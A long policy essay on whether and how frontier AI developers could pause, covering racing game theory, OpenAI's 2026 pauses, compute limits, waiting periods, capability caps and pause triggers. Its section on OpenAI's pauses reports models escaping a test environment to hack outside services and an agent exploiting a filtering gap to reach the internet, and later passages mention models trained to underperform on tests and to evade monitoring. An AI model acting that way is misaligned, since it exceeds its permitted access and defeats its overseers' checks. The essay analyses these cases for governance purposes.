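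The essay describes the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic calls the temptation to cheat in secret "enormous", since a developer that kept working during a pause "could inherit the lead". So T might well be far above 5. pF has to exceed T − 4. If T were 14, for example, pF would have to be above 10.

Yet Anthropic's conditional promise reads like that of a developer in a stag hunt, which would rather pause with its rivals than get ahead of them. Perhaps Anthropic puts its T at 3 and fears that some rival's is 5. If so, the rival continues whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic expects this and continues too, and both end up with 2. So one developer with a high enough T can prevent a pause that all the others want.

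### More rivals, and what they know about each other

The two-player, two-choice game leaves out how much care each developer takes while racing. The standard model of that is in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Researchers still build on this literature, and both *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cite the paper.

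In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

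Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. That is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to lower its own safety and overtake. If the teams are level, Δ is zero, so both drop all precautions and disaster is certain.

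Adding rivals makes things worse, because it brings the best two teams closer together. With n teams, the average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). More surprisingly, knowledge makes things worse too. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses safety of μ/(ne), which is higher than the average when everybody knows everything. A team that can see it is only just behind knows how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. For μ = 1 and e = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

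| Number of teams | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages are useful for showing the direction of each effect, not for estimating the real probability of an AI disaster. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams also reduces the chance of disaster, from 67% to 42%.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that being behind makes people reckless, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* indicates. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a similar race game. A company moves forward 1 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it doesn't, so a company one step behind a safe rival needs two unsafe rounds to catch up. The language models adopted more extreme policies than people did. But the risk in that game is a setback only for whoever is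 ahead, so the game is a poor guide to a disaster that would affect everyone.

The racing model supports Anthropic up to a point. A leader that pauses without doing safety work only reduces Δ, which leaves it less room for safety later. But safety work, s, also slows the leader down. At e = 1 the leader can use its entire lead for safety and still just win. At lower enmity it can give up more than its lead, because the follower would rather let a careful rival win than risk a disaster by racing. So under the model, the leader should slow down alone, within a limit, provided it uses the time to make its AI safer.

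The result about knowledge poses a problem for anyone designing a pause. Developers that inspect each other learn how close the race is, and if the agreement later collapses, they resume racing with information that makes the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the opposite concern, that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model includes neither the public nor agreements, so it can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

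### How much of a lead a delay costs

Whether a pause changes who leads depends on how long the pause is compared with the lead, but Anthropic argues on the assumption that a pause does change who leads.

Suppose the leader is three months, or about 13 weeks, ahead and its rivals move at the same speed. If it stops everything for six weeks, it loses roughly half its lead. A two-week stop loses about 15%. A rival overtakes it only if the pause lasts more than 13 weeks. With the June essay's doubling time of four months, a three-month lead means the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its nearest rival's can. After a six-week stop, that ratio would be about 1.3. The company would still have the best model, and its customers might not notice the difference.

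Most delays also cost less than their length on the calendar, because they stop only one activity, as Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining did.

On the other hand, a small delay that recurs with every new model can add up. Lifland estimated the effect of making a company wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. If the estimates roughly hold for a single company acting alone, a 14-day wait would use up at most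 a third of a three-month lead, and a 90-day wait could use up all of it.

The equal-speed assumption could be wrong in either direction. Rivals might work harder when they see a chance to take first place, as the racing experiments suggest. They might also slow down if part of their speed came from chasing the leader.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI tried slowing down alone twice in 2026, both times after its models had got out of their training or testing environments.

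The first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the company did not name the other four. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could restart. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

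OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. When it published the account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a good deal of other work on Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

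The monitoring may have set OpenAI back more than the pause did. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. If a fixed stock of chips has to do both, the models do about a sixth less work, equivalent to losing two months a year, and this loss continues after training resumes.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web and was supposed to have no access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of domain names and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system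 further. The August pause had stopped only certain kinds of training.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October after 11 days, counting from the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped a single run. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the full halt may have lasted only about a week. Radar Digital's article and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the restart. A rival that had agreed to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know about the restart much sooner.

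No published evidence shows that any rival gained from either pause. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also says a later halt in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. OpenAI did not quantify either effect, and it has a reason to stress the disadvantages of acting alone because it is now asking for rules that would also bind its competitors.

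However, a small gain for a rival would be nearly impossible to detect. If task length doubles every four months, a head start of 11 to 14 days corresponds to tasks about 6% to 8% longer, and METR's estimates are far too uncertain to show a difference that small. Anthropic had also paused some of its work over the summer, so the comparison is between two companies that had both stopped some work. The two episodes show that a frontier developer can stop for a week or two without an obvious disaster for its business, but they provide very little evidence about a pause of six months.

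Events in August and September are more informative about step 4 of Anthropic's argument, the claim that a lone pause starts no wider deliberation. By mid-August the frontier companies had signed a joint letter on pacing. On 6 September, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI had not already slowed down when he said this, since it announced the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. Three days later, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. The following week, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported Altman as saying that more emphasis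 on safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

That is more discussion than Anthropic had predicted. The pause did not cause all of it, since the hacking of Hugging Face alarmed people throughout the industry and would have started a debate anyway. But a pause is at least compatible with wider deliberation, and it gives the other companies something specific to respond to.

### Stopping first to bring others along

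In its 1 December reply to Amodei, the AI Futures Project made the most developed case for stopping early. Lifland, writing for the group, recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development should resume only if that failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

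This recommendation rests on Lifland and his colleagues' view that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think American companies cannot do enough by being careful on their own. They do not believe that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. If they are right, protecting a lead of a few months achieves little, because it will run out long before the alignment work is done.

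Suppose that in the game above, A moves first and B can see what A has done. In the stag hunt, once A pauses, B gets 3 by continuing and 4 by pausing too, so B pauses and A gets 4 as well. Pausing first works here because it removes B's doubt about what A will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 5 by continuing, so B continues and A gets 1. Whether to pause first therefore depends on which of these games the Chinese government and its companies think they are in, and the available evidence doesn't settle that.

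Stopping first can still be a reasonable gamble, because the country that stops can start again. Suppose that, compared with racing, a country loses 1 unit of benefit for each month it pauses alone and gains 2 for each month of a joint pause. A three-month trial then loses 3 units. If the trial has a 10% chance of bringing the other side in, the expected gain exceeds the loss when the joint pause that follows would last more than 15 months. With a 30% chance, it would need to last more than five months. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for stopping first, because it treats each month as a fresh start, whereas a country that stops for three months restarts three months further behind.

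The main weakness of the proposal is the signal it would send, because other governments would interpret a pause by one company very differently from a pause by the United States government. Condon recounts that when OpenAI stopped training in September, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had a security problem and that American policy hadn't changed. Lifland's argument works much better for a national pause than for a company acting alone, and Anthropic objected in its essay to "a unilateral pause by one lab", so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

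### An argument that every racer can use

The most damaging objection to Anthropic's argument is that its competitors can make the same one. Each lab can say that it takes safety more seriously than the others and that stopping would hand the lead to somebody worse. If every lab believes this, none stops, even though at most one can be the most careful. OpenAI now argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Governments can reason the same way about each other.

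The argument may still be sound when it comes from a company that really is more careful than its rivals. But outsiders can't identify such a company from what the companies say, since all of them would make the same argument. They would need an independent comparison of how careful each developer is, made by people with access to all of them, and no such comparison exists.

Critics of the objection seldom mention that, taken literally, it excuses only the leader from slowing down. If the company in second place stops, the leader stays the same, so steps 2 and 3 never happen. In the racing model, a follower that drops back increases Δ, which lets the leader take more safety precautions. A follower could reply that it intends to overtake the leader and then behave better, but that would be an argument for joining the race, which is a much larger claim than a reason not to leave it.

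The five steps also leave out a downside of continuing, because they assume that rivals would move equally fast whether or not the leader stopped. Amodei himself accepts that this assumption isn't quite right.

### The race to the top

Anthropic answers the charge that it is simply racing with what Amodei calls the "race to the top". The idea is that a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes its rivals to adopt them. In September, Amodei described it as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. In November, he said that it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

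His main example is hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that his strategy has a tension, because a company can pull others upwards harder when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

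Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the tradeoff is a bad one. He also noted that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the front but a much weaker reason to stay first, and the company could give up some of its lead.

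The race to the top and the case against pausing alone rest on opposite assumptions about rivals. If rivals copy responsible practices, they might also copy a pause before a dangerous step. If they instead use a competitor's pause to get ahead, it is less clear why they would copy any other practice that puts them at a disadvantage. Both could be true if pausing sets a company back far more than publishing safety research or letting in evaluators. That is plausible for a year-long pause, but not for the pauses of 2026, which lasted days or weeks. OpenAI stopped part of its training in the summer, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November. The causes were partly different, and nobody has shown that one company was following the other, but a race to the top that included pausing would look roughly like this.

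Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone is therefore strong when the leading company is considering a long, complete stop, a careless rival is close behind, and there is no sign that others will follow its example. The argument is weak against a delay shorter than the company's lead, particularly if the company spends the time on alignment and security, and it gives companies in second or third place no reason to keep up their speed. When a developer says it can't slow down alone, a government should ask how many weeks ahead it is and how many of those weeks it has already spent on safety, neither of which frontier developers publish.

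## Choosing what has to stop

Anthropic's June essay left "frontier AI development" undefined. Whoever drafts the agreement will have to define it, because a frontier developer may be pretraining one model while it runs reinforcement learning on another, tests new training methods on hundreds of small ones, uses its best model to write the code for all of this, and sells access to customers.

An agreement could restrict at least five things:

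| What stops | What this covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a compute limit | New large models | Better algorithms and small experiments | The limit must keep falling, so it reaches more and more harmless projects |
| All frontier research | Experiments and the search for better algorithms | Research under another label or on somebody else's chips | Someone has to classify every project |
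| Using new models to build their successors | Part of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research | Research by people and by older models | Slower research, though not by much if the wait is short |
| Deployment | Misuse by customers and, if the ban includes internal use, harm by the developer's own AI agents | Training | Lost revenue and less public knowledge of what models can do |
| Growth in measured capability | Progress from any source | Skills that the tests don't measure | Disputes over measurement, which comes only after training |

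### A limit on training compute

A compute limit is the easiest of these to write down, and a developer can work out in advance whether a planned run would break it. The usual estimate for pretraining is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the weights should change, for a total of about six operations per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.3 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework uses in setting its scope.

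The drafters have to settle some details that the formula leaves open. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many practice attempts, using about two operations per parameter per token, and the rule has to state whether those operations count. The rule also has to add up successive runs on the same weights, or a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and call the next 9 × 10²⁴ a new run.

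A bigger problem is that the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this happens. It puts models on a single capability scale and assumes that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where b represents the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. On average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

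The answer depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies k. Llama 2 gives a factor of four and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would later take:

| | Fourfold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Twentyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |
| After two years | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² |

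At the central estimate, if nobody revises a limit of 10²⁵, after two years it would allow a run with 36 times as much compute as the forbidden capability then requires. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year, while the frontier as a whole had been gaining 0.55. On those figures, even a complete freeze on the size of training runs would slow progress by a little less than half.

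The newest evidence suggests that compute limits are even weaker than this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the 2026 models, though it might have looked strict to someone relying on those estimates.

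In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. That is a fair correction, but it helps such agreements only for a while. If a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, its equivalent will need 5 × 10²⁵ next year.

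Lowering the limit every year, the obvious remedy, would eventually cover university projects and start-ups with no prospect of reaching the frontier. Even a fixed limit covers more models over time, because developers have been building bigger ones. Epoch AI estimated that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and projected that there would be around 30 if trends continued. Cutting the limit sixfold each year would add many more.

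How quickly the limit has to fall depends on what else the agreement covers. The sixfold estimate comes from years when researchers could run any experiment they could afford. If an agreement bans large runs but doesn't restrict experiments, developers will have spare chips for finding better algorithms, and the limit could lose its effect faster than before.

### Stopping the research

Those experiments already use a lot of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who said developers need the experiments to be sure of an algorithm before committing to a long, costly pretraining run. A rule about single training runs would miss nearly all of this work, so several researchers have proposed limiting research as a whole.

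*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. This work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. In the paper's example, a company cuts this share from 66% to 20%, and 51% of its compute then goes to serving customers. The company keeps its chips, and its revenue might rise.

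A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research is easier for companies to accept than a cap on the amount, but it weakens as they add chips. A company that cut the share from 66% to 20% and then grew to 3.3 times as many chips would be doing as much capabilities research as before. Frontier developers are buying chips as fast as they can, so the agreement would also need to cap the amount.

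This approach requires someone to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to cheat. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves out some safety work, some product development and service to customers, because companies could then use their remaining compute to make AI safer, and because outside access spreads power and information about what models can do. In doubtful cases they would count the work as capabilities research, since wrongly restricting a project does less damage than wrongly permitting one. They would ignore work that uses very little compute.

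That last choice is risky because, if better algorithms drive most of the progress, a small experiment might matter more than a large one. But a researcher usually has to test an idea at increasing sizes before using it in a big run, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on research compute would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, which a limit on single runs can't do. Of the five options, it probably fits the phrase "frontier AI development" best, and it would need the most intrusive checks.

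The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would settle bans case by case instead of writing a general definition. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and then negotiate bans on whatever alarmed either side. Roughly, everyone could see any code or result that any researcher could see, and could run the same experiments. The two countries could then ban methods that nobody had thought of when they signed the agreement. However, this openness would also spread every algorithmic advance. According to backslashN, the plan treated that as safe because inspectors would be watching every computer cluster big enough to use those advances. The less compute a frontier model needs, the more clusters inspectors would have to watch.

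### A waiting period for new models

Another option is to leave training unrestricted but limit what developers do with a model afterward. One of the five principles for legislation that Amodei set out in November is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would be a waiting period between training a frontier model and using it to develop better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that he proposed 60 to 90 days for companies generally and compared the wait to "a control rod" in a reactor. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days and could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

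Under the trial, after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it keeps the model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days, in the words quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The restriction then ends without the model having to pass a test, so extending it after a bad result would require a separate rule.

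During those two weeks, Claude agents running on the new model can't design experiments for the next Claude or write its training code, though agents running on the previous model can. Human researchers keep working, and any training run already under way continues. Under that wording, staff could also use the new model immediately for safety research or product work, and Anthropic could sell it. A rival that bought access might then use the model for its own AI research before Anthropic did.

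The AI safety researcher annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out a stricter version:

1. While a model is training, the developer regularly saves a copy, or checkpoint, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. A clock starts for that checkpoint. The wait begins at 10 days and might rise to 90 as models develop faults that take longer to find.
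3. Until the clock runs out, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. They may continue training it.
4. They may then use that checkpoint, but a later one has to complete its own wait.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with one specific incident, and a standards body confirms or revokes the decision.

The hash prevents a developer from testing one model and using another. The rule also applies to unfinished models, whereas Anthropic's clock starts "after training". A developer that keeps updating the same model could dispute when training ended. The rule would not stop anyone from training the next checkpoint, because such a ban would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

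How much a wait slows research depends on how much worse the older model is. Suppose new models arrive continuously and the length of task they can handle doubles every four months, as in the June essay. With a 14-day wait, the best model available for research handles tasks 8% shorter than the newest one does. With 60 days the tasks are 29% shorter, and with 90 days about 40%. These handicaps are modest, but if the doubling time fell to one month, a 60-day wait would leave researchers with a model that could handle tasks only a quarter as long. A fixed wait therefore restrains development more as development speeds up, so the comparison with a control rod is reasonable.

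Häggström thought a 14-day wait would slow development very little. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and after reading about the 14 days he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous point, which he considered optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and six 60-day waits to almost a year.

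Even those sums exaggerate the delay, because work continues during each wait. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Their results are close to Lifland's published estimates, but both come from the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. A better reason to adopt a wait is that it gives testers time to find a dangerous fault before the model is used to develop its successor.

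### Blocking deployment

A ban on external deployment is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because a developer can hardly sell a model in secret. It protects the public against misuse by customers. But the developer could still use the model for its own research, and would have more chips for that with no customers to serve.

Extending the ban to internal deployment closes this gap but prevents some of the work a pause is supposed to make time for. Safety researchers have to run a model to study it, and developers increasingly use strong models to monitor other models. The rule would therefore need to permit testing in isolated conditions, much as the stricter waiting period does. Even under a perfect ban on deployment, a developer could keep training models and store the weights to use as soon as the pause ended.

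### A cap on measured capability

The rules described so far are meant to slow the growth of capabilities by restricting an activity. An agreement could instead cap capabilities, or how fast they grow, and let developers decide how to stay under the cap. This would require a measure of capabilities that rival companies trust.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Developers average this over a long text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this case. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expected "further transformative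 capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, and proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI.

The proposal's timing was linked to a recent acceleration in pretraining progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026.

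Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why a limit should not rest on loss alone. Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, with almost the same loss. OpenAI's models show a bigger discrepancy, in the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from his paper:

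| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) similarly notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Kaplan also warned that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

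Developers can manipulate loss too. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their loss per token look lower, as Davidmanheim pointed out. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as one part of a larger set of rules, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates.

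Kaplan proposed combining several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The first of these measures already exists. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's index uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a mixture of public and internal tests. The method assumes that a model with capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets a score of

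σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α is larger when the questions are all about equally hard. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

This works well for following trends over years, but a cap on growth needs precise readings over months. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is as wide as the gap between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's version. In tests by Ho and colleagues, their method took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress under realistic conditions. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A government could reasonably start an inquiry on that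 evidence, but not accuse a company of breaking a treaty.

The scale's more basic problem is that its points may not represent equal amounts of improvement. A cap of, say, five points a year makes sense only if they do, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Five points might mean slightly better essays at one level and the ability to run a research project unaided at another.

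A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models have done better on coding tests than the index predicted and worse on a test involving images. A developer could stay under the cap with a model that is mediocre at most things but superb at AI research, the skill a pause most needs to restrain. It could also train its model to do badly on the tests, or make little effort to get good scores. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. An index is therefore better used to check whether the other restrictions are working than as the restriction itself.

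### Exemptions

Hardly anyone proposes to stop all work on AI, and each exemption gives developers a label under which to continue.

Safety research has the best claim to continue, since a pause is partly meant to make time for it. But "safety research" is also the easiest label to abuse, because the same work often makes models both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began largely as alignment research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Dean and Larsen deal with this by counting any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. That would restrict some valuable projects, though under their cap a company could still do them within its 20%.

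They would also have companies publish descriptions of a random sample of exempt projects, perhaps 30 at a time, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If 5% of the exempt compute went to disguised capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include some of it 79% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Even then, someone would have to recognise the disguised project from its description.

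Without an exemption for existing models, a pause would shut down services that over a billion people use. But the exemption shouldn't let developers keep improving those models. The gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet and the much larger gain from GPT-4o to o3 both came with hardly any change in pretraining loss, and a rule that allowed improvements to existing models could have allowed most of that progress. The exemption should cover only running a model whose weights no longer change, with an exception for security fixes. It also has to address customer data, since a developer can train its next model on customers' conversations with the current one. Dean and Larsen count such conversations separately for this reason.

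Narrow scientific systems are easy to exempt when they really are narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't write code or plan a research project. But a general model with extra training in chemistry is still a general model, so the exemption should depend on what a system was trained on and what it can do, not on its stated purpose. Even a truly narrow system can speed up AI development if it is built to design chips or make training code run faster, so an agreement would have to exclude those two uses from the exemption by name.

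## Deciding what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on it

Once the drafters have settled which activities stop, they have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on whether those conditions are met. Anthropic's June essay does not specify any of these. Its reason for a pause, that society and alignment research may not "keep up", is too vague for a treaty, though drafters could make at least part of it precise.

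### A test for keeping up

An agreement could define falling behind as when the wait for new work to be dealt with has passed some limit and is still growing. Suppose AI tools find 1,000 serious software flaws a week and programmers fix 600. The backlog grows by 400 a week, so after ten weeks it reaches 4,000, and a newly found flaw waits nearly seven weeks (4,000 ÷ 600) to be fixed.

The June essay describes two queues of this kind. The first is software vulnerabilities waiting for patches. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that patching them became the bottleneck. The second is Anthropic's own backlog of code awaiting review. Anthropic gave no waiting time for either, so outsiders can't tell how far behind the programmers were.

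For alignment, the comparable quantity is the time between a model misbehaving and a person noticing. If noticing takes two months and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the newest models can handle tasks 1.4 times as long by the time anyone starts work on the problem.

Legislation fits this approach badly, because a trigger that fired whenever the law lagged behind AI would have fired already and might never switch off. Amodei has described political institutions as very slow, and *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) reports his estimate that regulation is roughly a year behind the technology.

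### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who holds the data | How to game it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability level | The developer, then outside testers | Train the model to score badly | A harmless model sits unused | A dangerous model is already in internal use |
| The share of AI research done by AI | The developer alone | Relabel the work, or have a person sign off each step | Routine automation stops | Self-improvement starts without warning |
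| A serious incident | The developer, and sometimes the victims | Keep quiet, or call it a bug | Everyone stops for one company's mistake | The same fault persists in stronger models |
| A failed or missing safety case | The developer writes it and a reviewer reads it | Reword the standard | Poor paperwork delays a safe model | A persuasive but wrong argument clears a dangerous one |
| A social measure, such as job losses or a regulator's backlog | Statistical agencies and regulators | Change the definitions, or underfund the office that has the backlog | A recession or a budget cut stops AI research | The harm has spread before the statistics register it |

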